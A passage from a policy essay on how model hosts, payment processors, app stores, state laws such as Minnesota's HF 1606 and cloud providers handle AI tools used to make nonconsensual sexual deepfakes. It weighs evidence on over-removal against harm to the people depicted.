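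The 1,105 models advertised for sexual content involving minors are much more serious. Even this count does not separate realistic depictions from cartoons, which some countries treat differently, but a host that leaves such models up can hardly claim to be protecting ordinary expression.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues reported more than 34,000 models of celebrities. About a year and a half later, Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people. Part of the drop is probably real, because Civitai had banned such models in the meantime. But subtracting one figure from the other would exaggerate the ban's effect, because Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag, whereas Wang and colleagues found models through a few search terms.

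### What the variants add, and who builds on them

Deleting a variant makes little difference if the general model behind it can do the same thing. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the variants and the 18 general models they were built from. They gave each model the same 34 harmful requests and had another AI model rate the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The general models averaged 3.07. The variants averaged 3.42 on the kind of request each was made for, or 3.49 when the researchers added the uploader's recommended words.

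For many kinds of content, then, users could get much the same result from a general model that nobody proposes to delete. Models of private people are an exception, which an average harmfulness score doesn't capture. A general model has usually not been trained on images of the classmate, and the man's variant is harmful because it has learned her face.

There is also a little evidence about lawful use. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 software projects on GitHub that used one or more of the models, and identified only 15 designed for harmful services. The largest group was general tools for assembling image-making programs, and 48 projects were for research or testing. The researchers could not classify 240. The small share of harmful projects resembles the finding for the portrait model, which 1 per cent of its users misused. But 15 in 1,102 is not an estimate of the rate of misuse, because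 a person can use a general tool to make a fake nude, and hardly anyone publishes a project for something they do privately.

### Copies that outlast a ban

Wang and colleagues report that 40.76 per cent of the models were mirrored, meaning that one host had copied them from another. That figure depends heavily on a single site, an archive that publishes no content policy and only lists models from other hosts, so all 8,318 of its entries count as mirrored. On the other seven hosts, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or about 9 per cent, were mirrored.

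Of the archive's 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99 per cent) were for models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the archive. The share of all removed models still available there may be very different, and it cannot be calculated because Wang and colleagues do not say how many comparable models Civitai removed. The 997 would be nearly all of them if the total were 1,000, but only 2 per cent if it were 50,000.

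The figure does confirm that removal from one host often fails to end access. Some uploaders also disguise what their models are for, which defeats keyword-based moderation. But the archiving depends on fairly few people. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face, so a determined host could interrupt much of it.

One proposal is for hosts to share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that a file banned on one site can be blocked on the others. There is a strong case for this with models that sexualise children. For other models, sharing could spread mistakes and the strictest host's preferences. Three hosts prohibit or restrict sexualised poses. If the other four automatically followed a shared list, they would delete models that their own rules allow, and an uploader whose model was removed by mistake would have to appeal to several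 companies.

### Civitai and its card processor

In April 2025 Civitai adopted its strictest rules, banning models and images depicting incest, self-harm, hypnosis, certain fetishes or guns pointed at people. It also stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find. No new statute required these changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle a website's card payments. The rules went well beyond the law, since a drawing of a character under hypnosis, for example, is lawful almost everywhere.

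Civitai changed its rules on April 23, 2025. The next day, the archive added a large number of entries for Civitai models. New models in Wang and colleagues' count peaked that month, and they describe this as a sudden migration. It may have been partly a bulk import planned before the rule change, since an archive can list thousands of models at once, but the timing still suggests that users were preparing for deletions. New uploads to Civitai of the kind the researchers counted barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

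The new rules did not satisfy the processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that on May 19 Civitai announced it would stop taking credit cards that Friday. Users could then no longer pay by card for memberships or for the credits they spend on making images.

Three days after that announcement, Civitai told users that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The notice, *Policy Update* (2025), says that this was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and that the site had to finish within the week. The ban covered both harmless and sexual images, whether of private people or celebrities. Read literally, it also covered a model that an artist had trained on her own face.

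Civitai also blamed new laws in America and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on the day the site announced the loss of its card payments. But platforms had another year before the Act's removal duty began, and the Act probably doesn't apply to model weights. Payment pressure explains the one-week deadline better, though the law may have made payment companies more nervous.

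In the decision model, a host multiplied the fine by the chance that an item was unlawful. A payment processor can cut off a host over lawful material too, and the host then loses all its card income, not just the revenue from one file. If the processor objects to a whole category, the host's staff gain nothing by checking whether a particular model is lawful. Here the host feared losing its processor rather than being sued, but the effect on lawful uploaders was the same as in other cases of collateral censorship.

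Civitai's ban probably removed a lot of models. The site had 34,439 "Celebrity" models at the end of 2024, and would have had about 46,000 by May if users had kept adding 2,400 a month. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to save copies and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

If that estimate is roughly right and Civitai deleted all those models, about one in nine came back on another large host, despite that host's policy on consent. Copies on smaller sites and private computers would raise the share, but many of the deleted models probably became harder to find. That benefits the women they depicted, and the benefit may well be larger than anything the TAKE IT DOWN Act has so far achieved against models.

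Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes sexual deepfakes to see whether people had moved there after Civitai's ban. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers think may reflect such a move. But their data begin on June 9, more than two weeks after the ban, so they cannot compare the rise with normal activity before the ban.

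Other hosts came under the same pressure. Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Several hosts depend on the same few payment companies, so one company's policy can affect all of them, and an uploader who loses a lawful model may have no comparable host to move to.

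### The same pressure on game stores

Two game stores took similar steps that summer. In July 2025 Valve, which runs Steam, removed many adult games and added a rule against material that might break the standards of payment processors or card networks. The smaller store Itch.io went further and hid all its adult games from search and browsing before its staff had reviewed which ones payment companies would object to. It said it could not rely on creators' tags to identify those games.

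Itch.io's decision is good evidence of over-removal, because the store acted on a whole category without judging individual games. About a week later it began relisting free adult games, which need no card payment, so it evidently did not think the games themselves were unlawful. Mastercard denied that it had required any restrictions on games. Valve replied that it had dealt with processors and banks, which had cited Mastercard's rules. So a developer whose lawful game was removed could not tell which company had made the decision.

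The comparison with Civitai has limits because a reviewer can play a finished game but cannot see in advance the thousands of abusive pictures that a model of a real woman may produce. Deleting a whole category is easier to defend when staff cannot inspect what each item will produce and the people it may harm never agreed to the risk. Civitai's ban on hypnosis content protected no real person, so it looks much more like the removals from Itch.io.

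### California's AB 853

California's AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, includes a rule specifically for sites that offer AI models for download. The bill extends an earlier law that requires large AI companies to put hidden marks identifying the company and the system in the images, video and audio their systems make. Starting on January 1, 2027, AB 853 as signed forbids model hosts from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not add the required disclosures.

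Hugging Face had over 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues examined it, including more than 50,000 that turn text into images. The company's liability depends largely on how courts read the word "knowingly". If the state must prove that the staff knew a particular model added no mark, the company is safest if it tests nothing and waits for complaints. A complaint that names a model and includes an unmarked picture would then give the company that knowledge, much as a copyright notice does. However, courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and under that reading a host could not protect itself by declining to test.

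Testing everything would be expensive but possible. At five minutes each, 50,000 image models would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly two employees working for a year. Hugging Face, whose investors include Google and Nvidia, could pay for that. A site with ten employees would struggle, and it would also have to test every new upload.

The tests might also be inconclusive. The software that runs a model often adds the mark, so the same weights may produce marked pictures in one program and unmarked ones in another. A LoRA is only an add-on to another model and may not count as a "system". Anyone who has the files can also remove a separate marking program. A host could comply fully and still have little effect on someone who makes fake nudes at home.

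There are no figures on how many open models add such marks, but uploaders rarely include optional safety features. Wang and colleagues found an official filter for harmful pictures in only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their collection. These models were advertised for things the filter would block, so the share is probably higher among other models. If marks are similarly rare, the easiest response for a host would be to ask every uploader to confirm that their model adds them, and to delete the models of those who don't answer.

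That would remove many harmless models whose makers have lost interest. A model that draws landscapes may lack the mark, just like one that draws fake nudes. Deleting the landscape model would not be over-removal if AB 853 forbids offering it, but people would still lose a lawful tool. It would be over-removal if a host deleted a model because its uploader missed an email, even though the model adds the marks.

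### Open repositories under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly regulates the companies that develop or use AI systems. It exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to disclose that people are dealing with AI. It also spares developers of open general-purpose models some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers lose these exemptions if they charge for their work, but according to the Act's preamble, putting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it.

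All of this protects people who upload models but barely addresses the repository. A host might count as a "distributor", meaning a company, other than the developer or importer, that makes an AI system available in the EU. Gorwa and Veale, writing about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, warned that treating hosts as distributors would conflict with the rules that protect them from liability for what users upload.

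The Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to give uploaders reasons for a removal, is therefore a more immediate constraint on model hosts. Its heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and specialised model hosts are probably smaller. A model host's number of users is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because one person who downloads a model can make pictures of hundreds of people who don't use the site.

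### The missing count of lawful models

No study has counted the lawful models that hosts wrongly removed. The measurements cover models that stayed up or came back, because researchers can download their descriptions. A deleted model often leaves nothing to examine. When Hugging Face removed the singing Xi Jinping model, it also removed the page where users could have discussed the decision. Hugging Face publishes the removal requests it receives from governments and companies, but it had published only ten by November 2023, and the list omits what staff delete on their own initiative. Civitai's users have complained that its automated checks remove legitimate models, but complaints don't establish how often this happens.

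The archives that frustrate enforcement could help fill this gap. Researchers could draw a random sample from the 997 models that Civitai had removed and have lawyers judge each one against Civitai's rules at the time and, separately, against the law. Removing a model that broke neither would be a clear mistake, and the number that broke only Civitai's rules would show how much lawful material those rules remove. The sample would not represent all deletions, since people save the models they value, and researchers would have to check what each model does without generating abusive pictures.

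## App stores and image-generating apps in investigations and lawsuits

An app store should find it easier than any other company in the classmate's case to meet Kraakman's last two conditions, stopping the misconduct reliably and detecting it at low cost. Its reviewers can install an app, upload a photograph and check the image it produces before anyone else downloads the app. If they miss something, they can remove the app from the store the same day. Most iPhone owners get all their apps from Apple's store.

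The store also earns money from the apps it approves. Apple and Google keep up to 30 per cent of subscriptions and other in-app purchases, according to *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the first of three 2026 reports by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. One of the apps it tested, DreamFace, had brought in about $1 million, so the stores' share could have been as much as $300,000. Like the host of a popular paid model, a store therefore has a financial reason to leave such an app up.

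The group suspects that the stores have not been more careful because they earn this income. That may be part of the reason, but $300,000 is trivial for either company, and both have rules against such apps. It is at least as likely that nobody at the stores was trying hard enough to find them.

### Three rounds of searches

For the January report, the group's staff searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. If an app edited pictures or made videos, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they tried to put the woman's face on a naked body. They found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different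 apps.

Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, from April, used a stricter method. The testers opened new accounts, entered seven search terms and tried the top ten results for each. About 40 per cent of the apps they tested from each store could at least partly undress a woman in an image. The testers used search terms that someone looking for a nudify app would use, so this figure does not apply to photo apps in general.

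The April report also found that the stores were promoting some of these apps. In three searches, Apple's top result was an advertisement for one of them, and when a tester typed "AI NS", Apple's software suggested "image to video ai nsfw". Selling an app the top place in search results is harder to excuse than overlooking it in review among many thousands of others, since Apple runs all the advertising in its own store.

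For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, testers posed as 13-year-old boys. They set up two accounts per store, one with parental controls, and tried the first 15 results for each of 14 search terms. Across the four accounts, they reached 135 apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) gives the separate counts.

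| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple apps that could undress someone at least partly | 47 | 18 of 46 tested | 61, or 24 with parental controls |
| Google apps that could do so | 55 | 20 of 49 tested | 47, or 51 with parental controls |
| Apps that Apple then removed | 27 | 15 | 25 |
| Apps that Google then removed | 31 | 7 | 6 |

The October testers used more search terms and looked further down the results, so the rise from 64 apps to 135 does not show that the problem doubled. Parental controls cut the number of these apps on Apple's store by more than half and made no visible difference on Google's. The controls depend on age ratings, which both stores base on what developers say about their own apps. A developer who hides what an app does will probably not give it an adult rating.

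Removing apps from the stores also achieved less than it seems to, because the removed apps kept working on the test phones, just as downloaded copies of a model keep working after the original is deleted.

Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a test with a more useful denominator, because researchers at Cornell and Georgetown chose apps by what they do. They tried 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They found that 109 could make a fake nude of someone who had not consented, another 16 refused some attempts but not all, and the remaining 30 passed. A store that banned every face-swapping app would remove those 30, about one in five, and would also stop people from using the others for jokes and birthday videos.

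These tests also show that checking apps takes little effort. A few researchers found the apps with one photograph and a short request, so the stores' own reviewers could have done the same, and they would seldom have to guess, unlike a model host's staff.

### Whether a bikini counts

All three reports count apps that make a clothed woman appear in a bikini or underwear, as well as apps that make her appear naked. According to EconoTimes, the group did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce full nudity, and Apple objected to the label "nudify" for some of the editing apps.

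Google's rules ban apps that "degrade or objectify people", which the group takes to include adding a bikini to a woman's image without her consent. Google may read the rule more narrowly. A lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app, said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. Kindroid, a chatbot app, refused to show a woman topless but agreed to show her in a bikini. It told the group that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition".

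What the reports show about enforcement depends on whether the rule covers swimwear as well as nudity. In January, DreamFace made a test video of a woman dancing topless. A few months later it would no longer undress her completely, but it would still put her in a bikini. If the rule covers only nudity, publicity had fixed the app and the store had no need to remove it, but if it also covers swimwear, the store had missed the same app twice.

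The same software that lets a shopper see herself in a swimsuit before buying it can let a boy humiliate a classmate with a convincing picture of her in a bikini. Much of the scandal over Grok in January 2026 concerned pictures of this kind. An app cannot easily detect whether a photograph shows the user or someone else.

Some developers have already restricted images that may or may not break the store's rules. Facetrix told the watchdog group that it was removing or restricting its lingerie and bikini templates. Collart, a video app, said it would limit more pictures that were "not explicitly nude" but could be degrading. Both companies were responding to an email from the group, not to a court or a new statute. If Google allows swimwear, these are small cases of developers restricting more than the store's rule requires.

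### What the $3.9 billion counts

The October report says that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide, based on figures from the analytics firm AppMagic. A later article, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), says instead that Apple and Google themselves made the $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". Sherman is campaign director at UltraViolet Action, a feminist group that wants state attorneys general to act against the stores.

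The figure is what customers spent on the apps. Even if every dollar had gone through the stores at the highest commission, Apple and Google would have received about $1.2 billion between them.

The October total is more than customers spent on undressing people. The 64 apps in the January report had earned $117 million, or about $1.8 million each, while the October apps averaged about $29 million, sixteen times as much. The most likely reason is that the October testers also searched for ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which would bring up very popular apps that most customers use for something else. If a general chatbot like Grok is among them, the total also includes subscriptions from people who only ask it questions.

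It is unclear whether Grok belongs on such a list. In April its own app refused to undress the women in the test pictures, and the Tech Transparency Project left it out of the count. AppMagic's figures cover whole apps, so they don't show how much people paid to undress someone. The January total is probably closer to that amount, but it also includes some ordinary use.

### Apps that change after the review

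In these three investigations, testers mostly found apps that immediately did what they were asked. In November 2026, Wired reported on a network built to deceive reviewers. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake feature only after installation. The network was traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited.

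The total includes websites, so it does not mean that Apple and Google approved 400 such apps, though Sherman's article calls them all apps. Apple removed 19, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026).

An AI photo app usually sends the picture to the developer's server, which processes it and returns the result. The developer can therefore show a reviewer only harmless filters, then switch on the other features a week later without sending the store a new version. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch". To catch it, the store's staff have to test apps again after release, using accounts that look like a customer's.

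Testing the apps would not be very expensive. Suppose a store has 10,000 AI photo apps and a tester needs 15 minutes for each. Testing them all once a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time employees. These numbers are invented, and some developers would learn to recognise the testers. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, Apple and Google could easily afford it, though a small model host could not.

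### Apple's October rule

Apple changed its developer guidelines on October 16, 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the group's third report. The guidelines now ban apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery", and Apple tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features".

Apple's earlier guidelines already forbade much of this. They banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy", and Apple had removed dozens of nudify apps under them. Sherman agrees that the disguised apps broke the old rules. For apps whose only purpose is to undress people, the change words more clearly a ban that Apple was failing to enforce.

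The new rule may matter more for general photo editors. According to EconoTimes, it requires apps to prevent and remove such images, including those made with AI. A developer can therefore break the rule by failing to block a feature they never advertised or intended. In Gorwa and Veale's terms, Apple has moved from judging developers' intentions towards judging what an app could be used for.

That makes the rule easier to enforce, since a reviewer only has to type the request and look at the picture, but it also puts more lawful apps at risk. A large company can build a good filter, but a student who wrote a clothes-swapping app in her spare time may have to drop the feature, or Apple may reject the app because one test picture in fifty came out wrong.

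None of the investigations could have discovered wrongful rejections, because the testers began with apps that were in the stores, and rejected apps never appear there. Researchers could look for such rejections by submitting lawful apps themselves, for example a swimsuit-fitting tool that works only on a live picture of the person holding the phone. They would need to submit several versions, since a single rejection might have many causes.

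The October report contains one small sign of overblocking. The group mentions, without objecting, that both stores had blocked searches for the word "deepfake". A parent or teacher looking for an app that detects deepfakes would presumably have been blocked too.

### Thirteen apps in San Francisco

On July 17, Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against* that San Francisco's city attorney had sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps. By the next day, Apple had removed several nudify apps, according to Pal (2026) in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

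AB 621, a California law passed in 2025, extends liability for sexual deepfakes to companies that knowingly help others make or distribute them. A store that has received a letter like this, listing 13 apps, can hardly claim later that it did not know about them.

The quick response is what the theory predicts after a notice. But Apple had also removed apps after hearing from CNBC and Bloomberg, which cannot impose fines, so embarrassment may have been enough. The stores acted mainly on lists that other people had made, and three months later the October testers easily found more apps.

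A store might also treat its important customers more gently, which would be one sign of capture. In January Apple removed 27 of the apps the watchdog had identified, most of them from little-known developers. It did not remove Grok, despite calls to do so, but threatened to, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because Apple also warned several smaller developers, and by April Grok's own app was refusing the testers' requests.

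### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota passed a law, HF 1606, to stop people from making fake nude images. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use a tool that "nudifies" an identifiable person, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. Lawmakers approved it by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026.

The testimony explains why they did not think a removal deadline was enough. One woman told a House committee that a friend of twenty years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic pictures and videos. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. Women who don't know about such pictures cannot report them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares rules about distribution to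 putting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law was to take effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) gives the reason in a few lines: xAI had waited nearly three months, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The law took effect on August 1.

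On September 4 Frank also refused to suspend the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He cited the balance of harms and, again, the delay, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Those reasons concern urgency and the public interest, so they do not settle whether the law forbids too much.

The ban was in effect for two months. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put it on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The court could still uphold the law.

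xAI is not an intermediary for pictures that Grok makes, because it built the tool and can change what the tool will draw. The April investigation shows how much this matters. One of the apps the testers tried, Uncensored AI, sent its users' pictures to xAI for processing. It showed a test figure topless, although Grok's own app had refused such requests. The developer, in Tokyo, said he had had "no idea" that Grok could produce this, and tightened his settings. Apple's reviewers could have tested Grok thoroughly without learning anything about that app. xAI could have blocked the request for every app it supplies.

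The law also covers offering a nudification tool for "access, download, or use", and people download such tools from app stores and model hosts. A store would probably argue that Section 230 protects it because someone else made the app.

### Swimwear, satire and consent

The argument about overbreadth depends on how the Minnesota law defines "nudify" and "intimate part". The law defines nudifying as altering or generating a picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statute, which lists the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals.

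That list makes sense in a law about touching, but xAI objects that in a law about pictures it covers images with no nudity. Most swimwear, for example, shows the inner thigh. The company's other examples include a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman and pictures that an adult makes of herself.

The state hardly disputes this reading for swimwear. Its brief contrasts a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully dressed man whom software then shows in one. The state says the law applies only to the second picture, because that man did not choose to present himself that way. This reasonably explains the harm when the man objects, but the law has no exception for consent, so it would also seem to forbid the swimsuit-fitting app.

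The state's first reply about the politician is that the law exempts satire entirely, because nobody would take a parody for fact. Its second is that people can still make such pictures by hand in a program like Photoshop, because the law covers only tools that do the work automatically. The second reply would be unnecessary if satire were always exempt. The exemption is less certain than the state suggests in its brief, because a viewer can see that a picture is a joke and still believe that the chest in it is the politician's own.

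On consent, the state says that a woman who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is a good answer for nudes, since taking the picture takes little effort, but it works less well for someone who wants to see herself in a swimsuit she doesn't own.

xAI's last objection concerns liability without fault, since a company could break the law even if it bans nudification and enforces the ban. In Minnesota the risk begins with the first picture, not with a complaint. Suppose a picture earns xAI ten cents, and a forbidden one has a 1 per cent chance of bringing the full $500,000 penalty. If refusing a lawful request costs the company nothing, its filter should reject anything with more than a one-in-50,000 chance of being forbidden. A filter that strict would block a great many beach photographs.

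The state replies that xAI knows how to find illegal uses. The company says that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children. These figures can support either side, because they show that xAI can detect abuse but also that its rules had not prevented it.

### How many lawful pictures a ban would cost

The state also complains that xAI gave the court no figures on lawful pictures, only assertions that there are "many". An estimate in the state's own brief gives some indication. According to testimony from RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, about 65 per cent of the pictures made in the first 11 days of Grok's editing tool, some 3 million, were realistic and sexualised. The other 35 per cent would come to about 1.6 million.

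If xAI had met the law's demands by switching off photo editing, it would have blocked roughly one non-sexualised picture for every two sexualised ones. That is a far better ratio than a model host would get by deleting a general portrait model. The ratio is rough, though, because some of the sexualised pictures may have shown invented people or adults who had agreed, and the estimate comes from the worst days of the scandal, before X restricted the tool.

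xAI would not have had to go so far. It told the court that it can disable the nudifying feature selectively, and the state used this to argue that the law costs the company little. What a selective block does to lawful requests depends on where the engineers set it. The company's logs for August and September would show this. Researchers could compare the share of requests that Grok refused in Minnesota with the share in Wisconsin, where no such ban applied, and then have people judge a sample of the extra refusals. If most were requests to undress a stranger, xAI's warning about lawful speech would look exaggerated. If most were holiday snaps and cartoons of politicians, Minnesota would have a measured case of over-restriction by the company that made the tool.

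## Cloud providers and the evidence from customer checks in banking

xAI can count the pictures that Grok refuses to make, because people send their requests to its software. A cloud provider that only rents out the chips normally sees neither the requests nor the pictures. It knows its customers much as a bank does, by their names, payments and patterns of use, so proposals to deputize cloud providers borrow heavily from banking law.

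### What a cloud provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read public privacy policies and interviewed six companies to find out what providers already record.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address, login times | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
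| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job runs more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Partly, but the job runs more slowly |
| Code, training data and output | Not normally | No need |

Providers promise not to look at a customer's code or data unless a system repair or the law requires it. Some newer chips keep data hidden from the provider while they process it. The same technology might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully tested this in commercial use.

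The billing records are enough to estimate the size of a job:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the man who made fake nudes of his classmate rents one for ten hours and uses a third of its capacity, his job takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training the largest models, about eight million times as many. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips for months to reach that threshold, so a provider can spot one from the customer's invoices, but the man's invoice looks like any hobbyist's.

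Software can also guess what kind of job is running. In one test, programs trained on chip records told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the programs would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves in fairly standard ways.

Even 95 per cent accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 20 of which are large training runs that it must report. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job would flag 19 of the 20, along with about 5,000 others. If the provider first rules out customers who rent too few chips for a large training run, perhaps 100 jobs remain, and the program would flag the same 19 and only four others. The provider can't screen for fake nudes this way, because making them takes so little computing.

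### Why suspension is a blunt remedy

Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for providers to cut off an account. Providers cannot currently stop one particular model unless they can see the customer's code or data.

Suppose a photo-editing company rents its servers from a cloud provider and has 50,000 users, 500 of whom make fake nudes. A social platform could delete the pictures those 500 people post. If the cloud provider suspends the company, the other 49,500 users lose the service too, and the company may lose its website, records and backups. The provider could instead switch off one job or limit the number of chips the company can use, but it would have to know which job was making the pictures.

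A warning may therefore achieve more than a suspension, because the company can see its users' requests and block the unlawful ones, and the provider cannot. But a company that could lose all its servers has a strong reason to block anything doubtful, as Civitai did when its card processor threatened to leave. The provider would then have passed the pressure to over-remove on to its customer.

### The 2024 draft rule on customer verification

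In January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a draft rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed making cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. Hackers abroad had been renting American servers for attacks, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers carry out the checks. Americans would probably have had to answer questions too, because providers would first have had to work out which customers were foreign.

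The draft would also have required a report whenever a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to MoFo's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, this could cover every sufficiently large model, and the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical limits. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would "know" of such a transaction if it was aware of a high probability of one. This standard would make it harder for a provider to protect itself by not looking, but would give a cautious provider a reason to report customers it is merely unsure about.

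A third part would have let the Secretary, after an investigation, order providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. The order could have applied to one foreign person with a pattern of misuse, or to people throughout a country where many others had misused American cloud services. A software company in that country could have lost its servers because of other people's misuse.

The department does not appear to have finalised the draft by December 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks are based on an order he signed in January 2021.

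### Fake identities, privacy and cost

The bureau had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers can get around them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of the 2024 draft but also expected its measures to be ineffective. The bureau noted in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that other industries already run similar checks. This shows that checks are workable but doesn't address the objection that determined criminals pass them.

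Heim and colleagues note that false identities are a problem, since websites already offer AI-made pictures of fake identity documents. For the largest customers, they suggest the kind of investigation that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners. A provider could afford this for a customer spending $50 million, but it would cost too much to do for customers spending $50.

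Privacy is a harder problem. The bureau says its draft is consistent with European and Californian privacy law because the information is either unprotected or exempt. Heim and colleagues are less confident about Europe, where the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. They also mention that in 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A journalist who rents a server to publish leaked documents has good reason not to want a copy of her passport in the provider's files, even if the provider treats her fairly.

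Commenters also warned of high costs and of customers leaving for foreign providers. The bureau replied that its standards took account of a provider's size and risk, and that a provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption. Heim and colleagues would check only customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models. This would spare nearly everyone, including the journalist but also the man with one rented chip, so it would do nothing about nudify apps.

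### Export controls on rented chips

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but they have not generally stopped Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this gap has encouraged operators in South-East Asia and the Middle East to rent computing power to Chinese customers.

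The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require a licence for such access. The House passed it in January 2026, and the Senate had not yet voted on its version by July 30. The bureau would decide which chips, countries and customers to cover. The bill would apply if someone knew of the remote access or was negligent in not knowing, so a provider might be liable for failing to notice who its customer really was.

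*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, supports the bill and recommends that the Senate widen the bill's definition of cloud services. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog, warns that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies built on the understanding, held for nearly twenty years, that renting out computing power is not an export.

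On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued its own interim rule. The rule limits remote access to advanced AI chips and servers from certain countries, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to an alleged espionage scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. If the rule rests on existing export law, a provider challenging it could quote the Senate bill's sponsors. A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that under current law the bureau "has no authority to require a license".

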